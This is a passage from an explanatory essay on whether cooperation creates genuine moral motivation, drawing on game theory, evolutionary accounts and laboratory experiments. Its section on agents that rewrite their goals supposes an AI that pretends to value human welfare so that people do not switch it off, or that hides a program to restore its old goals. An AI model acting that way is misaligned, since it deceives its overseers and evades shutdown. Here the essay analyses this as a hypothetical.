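Forethought also doubts that past moral progress will continue by itself. Attitudes to slavery, women and democracy have improved in much of the world, but growing moral insight isn't the only possible explanation. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that happened to industrialise first and win the major wars held them. They may suit a post-industrial economy, in which case they could fade once human labour had no economic value. Or countries that trade together may have more reason to conform.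 Forethought also mentions research by Jackson and Medvedev, which it hasn't checked, that found a growing gap over 40 years between Western countries and the rest of the world on questions such as divorce and euthanasia.

Many past reforms happened because the people wronged protested and organised. Chickens can't do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain. So even if moral progress had been reliable for people who can speak up, that would be limited evidence that it would extend to those who can't.

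Agreement would also have to become much more precise. Two people who both conclude that only pleasure matters still have to agree on which experiences are the most pleasant and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. If there are no objective moral facts, Forethought sees little reason for people with different intuitions to give the same answers. If there are, people's beliefs are more likely to converge, but the truth may be so strange that they don't want to act on it.

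If people became wealthy enough to satisfy their selfish wants, even a weak concern for others could determine how they spent the rest. Forethought takes this argument seriously but points out that some selfish wants have no limit, such as the desire to own more galaxies than a rival. It estimates that billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of the about $800 billion they could draw from their wealth annually without reducing it.

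### Whether reflection brings views together

Forethought compares moral reflection to a long walk. Two people who start from the same spot and walk 10 metres in any direction will still be near each other, but if they walk 100 miles, a slight difference in direction can leave them very far apart. People have done little moral reflection so far, which may be why their moral views are still close. They may also become able to alter their own minds, which would open up many more directions for their views to take.

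We can model this as a random walk. Suppose two views start in the same place, and each moves 1 unit in a random direction at every step of reflection. After *n* steps, the typical distance between them (the root mean square) is √(2*n*), so it keeps growing as reflection continues. But if each view also moves a fixed fraction of the way back towards some common position before every step, perhaps because the arguments for that position are better, the typical distance eventually levels off.

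| Pull towards the common position at each step | Typical distance after 100 steps | Typical distance after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 141 |
| 1% | 9 | 10 |
| 10% | 3 | 3 |

Even a weak pull would therefore keep views from drifting apart indefinitely. That might be enough for people to live together peacefully, though not for the very precise agreement that Forethought thinks the best futures require. It also would not ensure that the shared position was good.

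*Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes how people's values could diverge or converge when they have to restate them in new scientific terms. Very similar values might end up far apart because small differences in how people restate them have large effects. For example, two people who both want to protect human life may discover that they disagree about whether an exact copy of someone is a second person. Alternatively, values that seemed unrelated might turn out to concern different aspects of the same thing.

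Some people think social reasoning itself would lead capable agents to share moral motives. If the members of one society wanted only paperclips and the members of another wanted only staples, both societies would probably learn that they can produce more when their members don't steal from each other and materials go to whoever can use them best. Human reflection sometimes seems to work similarly. People often find arguments that would have persuaded their former selves, and they tend to move towards the views of intelligent people who have thought about a question for longer.

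But people share assumptions and like to fit in, so we might see the same pattern among them even if other kinds of minds wouldn't converge. The two imaginary societies have also converged only on useful rules. Their members obey the rule against theft for the sake of paperclips or staples, so this convergence is structural. If the paperclip society found undefended staples, it would have no reason to leave them alone unless its members valued honesty for its own sake and applied it to outsiders.

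### Partial agreement and trade

Forethought is more hopeful about a future in which only some people converge on the right values and then trade with everyone else. It considers a minority as small as one in a million, or about 8,000 people today. A collector who badly wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can acquire most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because nobody else wants them as much. Similarly, a minority who cared about digital minds might pay the majority to treat those minds well, if the majority didn't have to give up much to do so.

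How much trade achieves depends on what the trading groups want. Suppose two groups each start with half of each of 100 galaxies. The figures below are invented, but the cases resemble Forethought's examples.

| What the two groups want | Share of its ideal that each gets without trade | Share that each gets with trade |
|---|---|---|
| One wants a pleasant Milky Way, and the other wants as many happy beings as possible anywhere | 50% and 50% | 100% and 99% |
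| One wants bliss and the other wants wisdom, and a shared society can provide 90% of both | 50% and 50% | 90% and 90% |
| Each wants as many people as possible to worship its own god and no other | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |

The two religious groups have the most similar values and the least to gain from trade. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of their essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn that this situation may become common, because groups that have satisfied their more modest wants may all start to want as many resources as possible. They still describe partial convergence with trade as the most likely way to get close to the best possible future. MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future will be worth about 5–10% of what it could be.

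Threats could make the future much worse. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he pays her. She can exploit his moral concern, whereas he would ignore her if he were completely selfish. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out such threats. If bad things matter as much as good ones, the value of the future falls only from 100 to 99 − 1, or 98. If bad things matter 100 times as much, it falls to 99 − 100, or −1, which is worse than nothing.

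### How moral conviction can cause conflict

Selfish traders can cooperate when they expect to meet again, so cooperation doesn't require moral convergence. Moral motivation can even make cooperation harder if the parties have different convictions. Forethought notes that coercion or ideological conflict can become more likely when groups express very different moral views.

Fearon's model helps explain why. When Ruth's town had a 60% chance of winning the valley and each town would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the valley's value in a war, both towns preferred any division that gave Ruth's town between 0.5 and 0.7. Now suppose each town believes that its god has given it the valley, and therefore values the land ten times as much. The same losses amount to only 0.01 of the valley's value, and the acceptable range shrinks to between 0.59 and 0.61. Peace is still possible, but a small mistake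 about the other side's strength could lead to war. If either town also thinks it would be sinful to give up any of the valley, there may be no division that both would accept.

Other moral convictions have the opposite effect. Suppose each town values the land as it did originally and still wants it for itself, but regards the other side's deaths as just as bad as its own. Each then counts the cost of war as 0.2 rather than 0.1, and the acceptable range widens to between 0.4 and 0.8. Whether moral motivation prevents conflict therefore depends on what the parties care about as well as how strongly they care.

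Agents who share a moral view may still fail to cooperate. Suppose everyone believes that parents should put their own children first, and acts on that belief. If two parents with sick children find a single dose of medicine, they may fight over it even though they agree completely about morality.

Two parents who gave equal weight to both children would want the medicine to go to whichever child needed it more. They might disagree about which child that was, but neither would have a reason to lie. Agents with the same impartial aim also have less reason to race to make demands. In the dispute over the cart, Ruth and Hal were each tempted to commit to taking 8 of its 10 units before the other did. If both wanted only the largest total, neither would gain by making a demand, because if either waited, they would get all 10 units between them whatever the other did.

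## How structure can produce moral motivation

Living among potential partners might make a selfish agent care about others, even if reasoning alone wouldn't. Ruth does better if other traders trust her, and being trustworthy may be the easiest way to seem trustworthy. If so, situations that reward trustworthy partners can gradually produce agents that really care about their partners or about fairness, and structural pressure and moral motivation can be parts of one process.

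Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, separate a "how" question about the mental processes behind moral behaviour from a "why" question about the advantages that led humans to have morality. Hal gives full weight because he thinks cheating is wrong, and he may think so because ancestors who felt that way had more surviving children. Both explanations can be true, because a motive can evolve because it was advantageous without being selfish. Similarly, people eat because they are hungry, not to have descendants, although hunger evolved because it helped their ancestors reproduce.

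This view still needs a reason why real concern should do better than pretended concern. The answer depends on what partners can see.

### Reciprocity and the emotions

In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, the biologist Robert Trivers (1971) explained how natural selection could favour helping an unrelated individual who may return the help later. In his best-known example, a drowning man has a one in two chance of dying if nobody helps him, and a rescuer has a one in twenty chance of drowning along with him. If the rescuer later needs the same help and the man he rescued provides it, each has reduced his chance of dying from one in two to about one in ten.

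Trivers proposed that many human emotions evolved to regulate such exchanges. Gratitude prompts people to repay help, guilt prompts them to make amends after cheating, and anger at unfairness makes cheating less rewarding. For this to work, partners have to know who helped and who didn't. Stevens and Duque (2016) point out that an animal playing tit for tat must recognise individuals and remember what they did. In a less demanding form of reciprocity, an animal helps if its last partner helped it, whoever that was. But an animal that does this can't single out cheats.

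A selfish trader with a good memory could reciprocate as reliably as a conscientious one, as long as doing so was in the trader's interest. But Trivers also gave a reason for partners to care about motives. Selection may favour distrusting people who help without feeling generous or guilty, because their help may be less reliable in future. Once partners look for these feelings, people can gain by faking them or by spotting fakes. Trivers thought each person has tendencies both to help and to cheat, and that upbringing affects how those tendencies show.

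### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can serve as commitments. A trader who would feel terrible about cheating is a safer partner, even in a single exchange with a stranger. Gauthier thought people had reason to adopt such a disposition, whereas Frank thought their emotions could supply it. The feeling helps a trader attract partners only if they can recognise it. Frank argued that they often can, because it is hard to blush or look sincere at will.

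A trader's clean record can also be evidence of a conscience, even though caution alone could produce such a record. Frank argues that people overvalue immediate rewards, so a merely prudent trader will sometimes take a small gain today at the risk of a larger loss later. Guilt makes cheating unpleasant straight away, which helps a conscientious trader resist. Traders with clean records will therefore include a higher proportion of conscientious people than the market as a whole.

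Frank also explained why some cheats survive. Suppose conscientious traders always send full sacks, and can give up 0.3 units to examine potential partners closely enough to avoid every cheat. A trader who does this gets 3 − 0.3, or 2.7. One who doesn't gets an average of 3 multiplied by the share of traders who are conscientious, so checking is worthwhile only if that share is below 90%.

When fewer than 90% of traders are honest, honest traders check and get 2.7, while cheats can trade only with each other and get 1. If the more successful type spreads, the honest share rises. Above 90%, honest traders stop checking and cheats get more than 4.6, so the honest share falls. The market settles at about 10% cheats. If checking cost only 0.03 units, it would settle at about 1% cheats.

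### Competition for partners

Baumard and colleagues explain fairness by competition for partners. Suppose Ruth and Hal can earn 10 units by running a stall together, and each could do equally well with somebody else. If Hal offers Ruth 4, she leaves. If he offers 6, he keeps only 4, when another partner would have let him keep 5. People who offer less than others find no partners, and people who offer more let their partners exploit them, so the best policy is to share the costs and benefits equally.

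Equal sharing in this sense takes account of what each person contributes. If Ruth's bread brings in twice as much as anyone else's, she can get better offers elsewhere and won't stay for half. Baumard and colleagues argue that people's sense of fairness follows the same pattern, giving weight to effort, talent and existing rights.

Partner choice works only if people can see, or at least hear about, how a candidate treated earlier partners. They must also be free to leave. If Hal owns the only stall, he can offer Ruth 2 and she may have to accept.

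Baumard and colleagues think people evolved a real sense of fairness, rather than a selfish trader's willingness to divide the takings fairly only when somebody might find out. One likely advantage of this sense over calculation is that it protects people who, like Hume's overconfident knaves, misjudge which frauds will stay secret. But competition for partners doesn't help people whom nobody wants as a partner, such as those downstream of Ruth's mill.

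### How often like meets like

The explanations from Trivers, Frank, and Baumard and colleagues all rely on partners knowing something about each other. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) showed that a kind of moral motivation can evolve even if everyone's motives are hidden, as long as people with the same motives meet more often than they would by chance.

They describe an agent who cares partly about her own payoff and partly about what she would get if everyone acted as she does. If she does *x*, her partner does *y*, and π(*x*, *y*) is her own payoff, she maximises

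(1 − κ)π(*x*, *y*) + κπ(*x*, *x*).

The number κ, between 0 and 1, is her *degree of morality*. At 0 she is selfish, and at 1 she does whatever would give her the highest payoff if her partner did the same. Alger and Weibull relate the second case to Kant's principle of acting only on rules one could want everyone to follow. In the exchange of sealed sacks, Ruth would value her options as follows.

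| Ruth's choice | If Hal cooperates | If Hal defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3(1 − κ) + 3κ = 3 | 0(1 − κ) + 3κ = 3κ |
| Defect | 5(1 − κ) + 1κ = 5 − 4κ | 1(1 − κ) + 1κ = 1 |

She cooperates with a cooperator if κ is at least 1/2, and with a defector if κ is at least 1/3. If κ is 0.4, she cheats honest partners but sends full sacks to those who cheat her, as did the trader in the first section who cared half as much about her partner as about herself.

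These thresholds assume that Ruth must either cooperate or defect. If she can also cheat at random some of the time, a formula in the 2012 working paper by Alger and Weibull implies that two traders with the same κ never cooperate when κ is 1/4 or less, cooperate two-thirds of the time when it is 1/2, and always cooperate only when it is at least 2/3. Occasional cheating is harder to rule out because it would do less harm per fraud if everyone did it. If everyone always cheated, each trader would lose 2 for each fraud she committed. If everyone cheated only rarely, the victim of each fraud would lose 3 and the cheat would gain 2, so a trader who was equally often victim and cheat would lose only 1 for each fraud she committed.

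The κ that evolution favours equals the *index of assortativity*, σ. For a new and rare type, σ is the chance that it meets its own kind. Suppose everyone in a market does *y*, and a few newcomers arrive whose motives lead them to do *x*. They meet each other with probability σ and an established trader otherwise, so their average payoff is

(1 − σ)π(*x*, *y*) + σπ(*x*, *x*).

An agent whose κ equals σ maximises this expression. If everyone in the market is like that, newcomers who act differently do worse and can't spread. If the established traders' motives lead them to act in some other way, newcomers can find an action that earns more. The proof relies on some technical conditions and applies to encounters between two people in the same position.

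Siblings show how σ can be positive. Suppose each child inherits a disposition from one parent at random, and Ruth got a rare one from her mother. Her brother has an even chance of inheriting it too, so σ between siblings is 1/2. For strangers who meet at random, σ is 0, and selfishness is stable if motives are hidden. Alger and Weibull think σ is often positive because people tend to deal with relatives, neighbours and others who share their religion or culture.

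According to earlier work that Alger and Weibull cite, evolution usually favours something other than pure selfishness when people meet at random but can see each other's motives. The favoured motive may be spite rather than kindness, since others may give way to someone they know to be spiteful.

The morality in this model covers only the people in the exchange. Suppose the only people who drink from the stream own no mills. When Ruth considers how she would fare if every miller fouled it, she finds that the dirty water would not harm her, so she would foul the stream even if κ were 1.

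A comment on *The curious case of pretty good human inner/outer alignment* attributes human niceness mainly to similar individuals tending to meet each other, because genes spread locally. The commenter doubts that this would help with powerful AI systems, because they will not have evolved alongside us and will have very little reason to think their choices are correlated with ours.

### Moral types in a simulated society

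Ziheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, let different moral types compete in a simulated hunter-gatherer society of language-model agents. Each run began with eight agents, two of each type. Universal agents were prompted to care about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who showed similar concern, kin-focused agents about their families, and selfish agents only about themselves. The agents could gather plants safely or hunt for more food at the risk of injury. They could also share food, talk, rob, fight and have offspring, who inherited their type.

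The researchers ran the baseline eight times and each variation four times. The table gives the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps. Several types could survive in the same run.

| Condition | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with plentiful food and visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
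| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the baseline, kin-focused agents took help from universal agents and spent their surplus on their own children. They also did best in the baseline with two other language models. When food was scarce, reciprocal agents shared with each other and shut out free riders, while selfish agents sometimes attacked one another.

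When the researchers hid the agents' types, universal agents survived in every run. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperators for selfish agents and lost good partners, a problem universal agents avoided by helping everyone. Selfish agents still died out every time, because the other agents could see robberies and fights and soon worked out who was selfish. A selfish agent that could also hide its conduct might have done better.

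Ziheng and colleagues conclude that cooperation is the main driver of survival, and that universal concern does best when others are hard to judge. The runs with hidden types fit the second claim, but reciprocal agents survived more often than universal ones when there was less time to talk. The samples are very small. If universal agents had a 50% chance of surviving each run, they would survive all four about 6% of the time.

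The selfish agents also had a handicap unrelated to cheating. The researchers defined them as having children but not looking after those children, and newborns in the simulation usually needed food from a parent. Because the prompts supplied the motives, the simulation can suggest which motives help agents survive, but not whether structural pressure would make a selfish agent start to care.

### Agents that rewrite their own goals

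An agent that could edit its own goals might acquire new motives without evolving them. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that adopts promise-keeping as a final goal. Or suppose an AI wants only to make paperclips, and people can switch it off. If it changes its goals to give their welfare half the weight, and lets them verify the change, they may leave it running.

This gives the AI a reason to change only if other agents' treatment of it affects how well it achieves its goals, and they can see at least part of those goals. Suppose it could make 20 tonnes of paperclips without people's trust, or 100 tonnes with it. If it sincerely devotes half its resources to people, it makes 50 tonnes, which is better than 20. But if it only pretends to change, it makes 100 tonnes unless people discover the pretence and switch it off. Pretending is therefore better for it if they have less than a 50%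 chance of finding out.

The ability to edit goals also gives others new reasons to be suspicious. An AI could sincerely change its goals but leave behind a hidden program that later restores the old ones. A good reputation would mean less if the agent that earned it could have different goals tomorrow.

The changes would not have to be kind, either. An agent might make itself hate getting a small share of a bargain. This would be another way to commit to a greedy demand, as Ruth and Hal were tempted to do over the cart.

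How much an agent would change its goals depends on its rivals. A dominant agent has no need to change them to please anyone. In fierce competition between equals, agents might have to give up nearly all their original goals in favour of ones that attract allies and deter enemies. Their goals might then converge on whatever helps an agent survive, which could exclude concern for anyone who was no use as an ally.

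### Whether other minds would take the same route

Some people hope that AI systems trained among other agents will become kind much as humans did. They point out that sociopaths remain a minority, apparently because people can often tell who really cares about them. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares (2022) disagrees. He assumes that kindness helped our ancestors mainly by making alliances easier to form. An AI could get the same benefit from a record of honesty, from making its thinking easy to read, or from merging with its allies, without having to care about anyone.

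The way humans developed moral motivation also seems to have depended on their limitations. Frank's argument assumes that people can't fully control their facial expressions and that they have a weakness for immediate rewards, which guilt can offset. An agent that could imitate any sign of sincerity and weigh distant losses accurately would gain much less from feelings such as guilt.

Soares also thinks empathy may depend on how human brains work. People may use much the same mental machinery to understand others as to understand themselves, so imagining someone's pain is itself painful. An AI with a different design might predict pain accurately without feeling anything similar. Even if it adopted some of its partners' goals, it could differ from us in how long its patience lasted or in what kind of power would corrupt it, so people wouldn't know what to guard against.

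His last argument is that an AI might lose its kindness by reflecting on it. The AI might be kind to particular people but ruthless when it thinks abstractly about game theory. If it noticed the conflict, it might replace its kindness with some other way of getting along with partners. Or it might discover that it cares only about people it can see, and drop that concern rather than extend it to everyone else.

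One commenter on *Niceness is unnatural* replies that an agent that already valued altruism, and approved of valuing it, would avoid changes it expected to destroy that value. Another asks how an agent would choose between possible sets of final goals, since giving up a final goal involves more than finding better means to the same ends. If Ruth loves her children, learning that such love helped her ancestors to reproduce gives her no reason to stop. These are good points about an agent whose concern for others is already secure, but they are less reassuring about one that is still working out what it values.

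Another reply is that engineers could study how human social instincts work and build something with the same effect, without repeating human evolution. That may be possible, but the AI's kindness would then come from its designers' choices rather than from its dealings with its partners.

### Whether the motives last

Motives can outlast the advantages that produced them. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* points out that people regularly give up genetic fitness for other things they value, for example by using contraception or adopting unrelated children. The essay also argues that if an AI cared about goodness only the way people care about genetic fitness, a future shaped by it wouldn't be particularly good.

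Moral motives can disappear from a population even if every individual keeps hers for life. Suppose traders now exchange sacks once with random strangers, and nobody can see anyone else's motives. Conscientious traders always cooperate and selfish ones always cheat. Each trader's number of children is proportional to 20 plus her average payoff, and her children inherit her type. If 1% of traders are selfish at first, they become a majority after about 59 generations, which is roughly 1,500 years for humans. The change could be much faster if apprentices copied whoever was richest.

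An agent that can edit its own goals could quickly remove its concern for others. But if the concern is real, the agent has a reason to keep it, because it can foresee that its partners would suffer without it. The conscientious traders might not want their descendants to become selfish either, but each controls only her own conduct.

Concern for others may also have conditions the agent doesn't know about. Ruth may sincerely care about her partners today, yet lose interest in them once she is rich enough not to need them. This could happen if concern for allies helped her ancestors only while they depended on those allies. She could honestly say now that she will always care, but her behaviour while she still needs partners wouldn't show whether she is right.

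## Experiments with people

Nobody can see whether Ruth's honesty comes from conscience or from caution, but experimenters can change her situation and watch what she does. If the same people cooperate when a game may continue and stop cooperating when it can't, their motives haven't changed, so the difference must come from the situation or from what they expect others to do in it.

### Games that may continue

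In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) paid 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to play prisoner's dilemmas anonymously on computers. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. The chance of continuing was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, depending on the game, so games lasted 1, 2 or 4 rounds on average. This chance served as the discount factor δ, since the rounds followed each other too quickly for impatience to matter. In the other sessions, the students knew that a game would last exactly 1, 2 or 4 rounds. No two students met in more than one game, and nobody's conduct could influence the partners they met later.

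The table gives the share who cooperated once they had played three games of a given kind.

| Expected length | May continue: first round | Known length: first round | Known length: last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 rounds | 31% | 13% | 7% |
| 4 rounds | 46% | 35% | 11% |

In games with a 3/4 chance of another round after each one (δ = 3/4), 35% of players cooperated in the fourth round, compared with 11% of those who knew the fourth round was the last. Both groups had already played three rounds with the same partner, so familiarity doesn't explain the gap.

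Dal Bó also tested whether people respond to the exact threshold for cooperation. In both versions of the game, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 100 points and the cooperator earned 10. In the first version, two cooperators got 65 each and two defectors got 35, so selfish players could sustain mutual cooperation only if δ was at least 0.54. In the second, these payoffs were 75 and 45, and the threshold was 0.45. When δ was 1/2, both players cooperated in 19% of rounds in the second version, where mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, and in 3% of rounds in the first, where it wasn't.

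Over all rounds, people cooperated 38% of the time when the chance of another round (δ) was 3/4, and 9% in single encounters. About three-quarters of the cooperation therefore depended on the prospect of another round. Not all of this was necessarily selfish, because people with a conscience might also defect in a single encounter if they expected their partners to cheat.

### When people learn to cooperate

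Earlier experiments found that the future made much less difference. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, argue that this was because people played only one repeated game under each set of conditions and had no chance to learn. They pooled 15 studies in which people played many repeated games with a series of partners, covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. They used these data to estimate how many people would cooperate in the first round of a game with payoffs equivalent to 4, 3, 1 and 0.

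| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners behave much the same whether or not the game is likely to continue, but the two groups diverge as they gain experience. They are partly learning what other people are like. A player whose last partner opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next partner, who was usually a different person.

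By the seventh game, 49% of people cooperated in the first round if cooperation was an equilibrium, and 14% if it wasn't. But being an equilibrium didn't guarantee that people would cooperate. In one experiment, δ was 3/4 and the payoffs were equivalent to the usual 5, 3 and 1, except that a cheated player lost 15 instead of getting nothing. Selfish players could sustain cooperation, since δ was above the threshold of 1/2, yet very few people tried. For cooperation to be worthwhile, a player had to be at least 80% sure that her partner would reciprocate. In another experiment, where δ was 7/8 and there was little to gain or lose from cheating, she had to be only 5% sure, and 86% of people cooperated.

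The results support the stricter threshold that Blonski and his colleagues proposed, at least as a necessary condition. When cooperation was an equilibrium but did not meet that threshold, people cooperated about as rarely as they do in single encounters. When it met the threshold, 56% cooperated by the seventh game, but the rate was low in some experiments that barely met it. People cooperated at high rates only when they needed very little confidence in their partners.

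Dal Bó and Fréchette report that their main results hold when they exclude the studies they wrote or co-wrote, which supplied 73% of the people in the pooled data. The comparison with games of known length is less certain, because a study of contributions to a shared fund found that people contributed no more when the end was uncertain, although their contributions fell less sharply between the first and last rounds.

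People can also cooperate without a fixed partner. In *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future*, Camera and Casari found that anonymous strangers who met repeatedly could sustain cooperation without formal enforcement, and that some ways of monitoring and punishing each other significantly increased cooperation.

There is a little evidence on whether more capable people cooperate more. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment by Proto and colleagues in which people took an intelligence test and then played repeated games with others who had scored similarly. When δ was high, the groups behaved alike in their first game, but the high scorers then learned to cooperate and the low scorers didn't. This difference didn't appear when δ was lower. These results are what we would expect if intelligence helps people learn which strategies earn them more, but they come from a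 single experiment, and Dal Bó and Fréchette don't consider the link with intelligence well established.

### Whether generous people cooperate more

If people cooperated mainly because they cared about their partners, the most generous people should cooperate the most. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, tested this with 278 people, mostly students in the Boston area. They measured generosity with a *dictator game*, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Each participant could share $6 with a stranger who was not in the other games. Fewer than half gave anything, and the average gift was $1.07.

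The participants had already played a series of repeated games with δ at 7/8. Cooperating meant giving up 2 units so that the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. To imitate accidents, the computer reversed one move in eight, and players couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. Cooperation was an equilibrium except when the partner gained only 3.

In that version, people who gave money in the dictator game cooperated more, by an estimated 16 percentage points. In the other versions the estimate was 4 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Selfish players may even have been less likely than generous ones to defect throughout when cooperation was profitable, but that result fell just short of statistical significance. Generosity also didn't explain why some players waited for several defections before retaliating.

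Generosity seems to matter most where structural pressure is too weak to sustain cooperation, but the evidence for this contrast is thin. Only 72 people played the version without a cooperative equilibrium, and its difference from the other versions was statistically significant only when the researchers controlled for characteristics such as age and gender.

The dictator game may also miss the motive that matters. Hal thinks cheating is wrong, but he may see no duty to give money to a stranger who has done nothing for him. He could keep the whole $6 and still never pad a sack. But the game does measure something real. Dreber and colleagues cite research in which people who gave more in the game were also more likely, months or years later, to return money that reached them in a misaddressed envelope.

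The participants also rated their reasons for cooperating. A large majority rated earning the most points in the long run above helping the partner, doing the right thing or not upsetting anyone. These answers are fairly believable because they don't flatter the participants.

### Knowing that a round is the last

Comparing different people in different games leaves it unclear what any one of them would do if there were no more rounds. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, addressed this with a game in which a leader moved first and a responder second. Before learning whether a round was the last, each player chose what to do if it was and what to do if it wasn't. The responder also chose separately for a leader who cooperated and one who defected.

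Responders didn't face the problem of assurance, because they decided what to do when the leader had definitely cooperated. In that case, 48% of responders also cooperated if the game was going to continue, and 21% did if it wasn't.

| Responder's plan | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| Always defect | 44% |
| Return cooperation, but defect if the round is the last | 33% |
| Return cooperation even in the last round | 6% |
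| Always cooperate | Under 5% |
| Other | 13% |

Players who returned cooperation only when more rounds could follow accounted for 57% of the responders' cooperative actions. This strategy earned almost exactly as much on average as constant defection, so these players weren't simply confused about how to make money.

The main experiment had only 30 responders, so the true share who would repay an honest leader in the last round could plausibly be from about 10% to 40%. Each pair also played only one repeated game. Since people learn with practice to cooperate for strategic reasons, Reuben and Suetens think they may have underestimated how common such reasons are. In control sessions, other people played the same game without making plans in advance and behaved similarly.

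The chance of continuing was 60%, just under the 61% that players who knew each other to be selfish would have needed to sustain cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment by Cabral and colleagues that used a different game, in which cooperation was an equilibrium. There too, players who could make their choices depend on whether a round was the last behaved more selfishly in the last round.

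### Cooperating with nothing to gain

Cooperation in a single anonymous encounter is the hardest kind to explain by structural pressure. Dal Bó and Fréchette's data cover six sets of payoffs for such encounters. Depending on the payoffs, between 5% and 42% of people were still cooperating in their seventh game, each time with a new partner. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1996) compared single encounters with games of known length and concluded that neither altruism nor concern for reputation could explain the results alone. Reputation can't account for cooperation in a single encounter, and their model of altruism didn't fit how people played the longer games.

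People will also pay to punish a cheat they will never meet again. In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) put 240 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 units in every round. For each unit that anyone paid into a shared fund, each of the four members received 0.4 units. If all four paid in everything, each ended up with 32, but a student who kept her 20 while the other three paid in theirs ended up with 44. The groups changed after every round so that no two students met again.

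In some rounds, students could see what the others had contributed and spend 1 unit to take 3 from someone. Suppose a free rider gains 12 units by keeping her money. If the other three each spend 2 units on punishing her, she loses 18 and would have done better to contribute. None of the three gets anything back, because the group is about to break up. A selfish student would leave the punishing to others, yet more than four-fifths of the students punished someone at least once. Contributions rose when punishment was possible and fell when it wasn't.

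The punishers created structural pressure for everyone else, but no such pressure led them to punish. It's less clear whether their motive was moral. They may have been enforcing a norm for its own sake, or they may have been angry and enjoyed hurting someone who had taken advantage of them.

Some researchers think that people who cooperate or punish in such experiments are following habits from ordinary life, where encounters are rarely final and others usually find out how someone behaved. Dal Bó suggests that people seldom face a clear last round, so a few of them may have trouble adapting their everyday strategies to the laboratory. In his one-round games, cooperation fell from 26% in the first game to 5% in the tenth, which fits the idea that people were gradually losing a habit. But they might instead have been willing to cooperate at first and stopped after meeting too many cheats.

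Experimenters can also create such habits. In one experiment, long-run cooperation was about 15% in one set of games and 85% in the other, and people who had got used to cooperating were then much more generous to strangers who couldn't repay them. Dreber and colleagues found no sign that the payoffs in their own repeated games affected how much people gave away afterwards. They suggest that the results may differ because the games in the other experiment, where the gap in cooperation was much wider, shaped behaviour more strongly.

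If an hour of profitable cooperation can have this effect, a lifetime might have a much larger one. This fits the view that structure produces moral motives, but experimenters would need to raise the stakes to rule out habit.

Participants may also want the researcher to think well of them, since they are often anonymous to their partners but not to the person who pays them. Dreber and colleagues note that how much people give in dictator games depends partly on whether the experimenter can tell who gave what.

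### People who care little about others

People with strong psychopathic traits, such as callousness and a willingness to manipulate, might show how agents with weak moral motivation behave. If structure is enough, they should cooperate when it benefits them and defect otherwise.

The results are mixed. *Neural correlates of social cooperation and non-cooperation as a function of psychopathy* (Rilling and colleagues, 2007) had 30 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in a brain scanner. Those with higher psychopathy scores, especially the men, defected more often. Repetition ought to have given them a reason to cooperate, so this seems to count against the structural account if defecting was a mistake. *Diminished cooperativeness of psychopaths in a prisoner's dilemma game yields higher rewards* (Mokros and colleagues, 2008) compared offenders with strong psychopathic traits with healthy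 volunteers, and found that the offenders cooperated less and earned more. This fits the structural account if their partners put up with being cheated, because a selfish player then has no reason to stop.

*The strategy of psychopathy* (2013), by Gervais and colleagues, suggests that callous people can be selective about whom they cooperate with. About 100 students talked in small groups and then played a single, unannounced prisoner's dilemma. The more callous and manipulative students were especially likely to defect when their partner had interrupted them a lot, or when they had found no sign that the two of them might meet again. They seem to have treated people according to how useful a future relationship would be, as Ruth would if she had no conscience.

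Most of the people in these studies were students with moderately high psychopathy scores or men in custody, and neither group is a good stand-in for a capable agent. Psychopathy questionnaires usually measure impulsiveness as well as callousness, and an impulsive person may cheat a regular partner because he doesn't think about the later consequences. An agent that planned well and cared about nobody would be less likely to make that mistake and more likely to notice when it could cheat safely.

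Selfish people also play with others who may have consciences, and this affects which choices are in their own interest. In Reuben and Suetens's game, players who all knew each other to be selfish would have had no reason to cooperate. Under some simplifying assumptions, though, a selfish responder did better by returning cooperation than by always defecting if more than 2.8% of leaders would cooperate, even in the last round, with someone who had cooperated with them. Almost any group of people recruited for an experiment will contain that many such people. A group of equally clever agents might contain none, and its selfish members would then have no reason to cooperate.

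## Cooperation among organisms, outlaws and states

Root fungi have no consciences, yet they have exchanged nutrients with plants for more than 400 million years. Cooperation among pirates, soldiers and governments is harder to interpret, but they had much more at stake than students playing laboratory games for a few dollars. In each case we can ask who could retaliate against a cheat, who was watching, and what happened when those conditions changed.

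### Plants and root fungi

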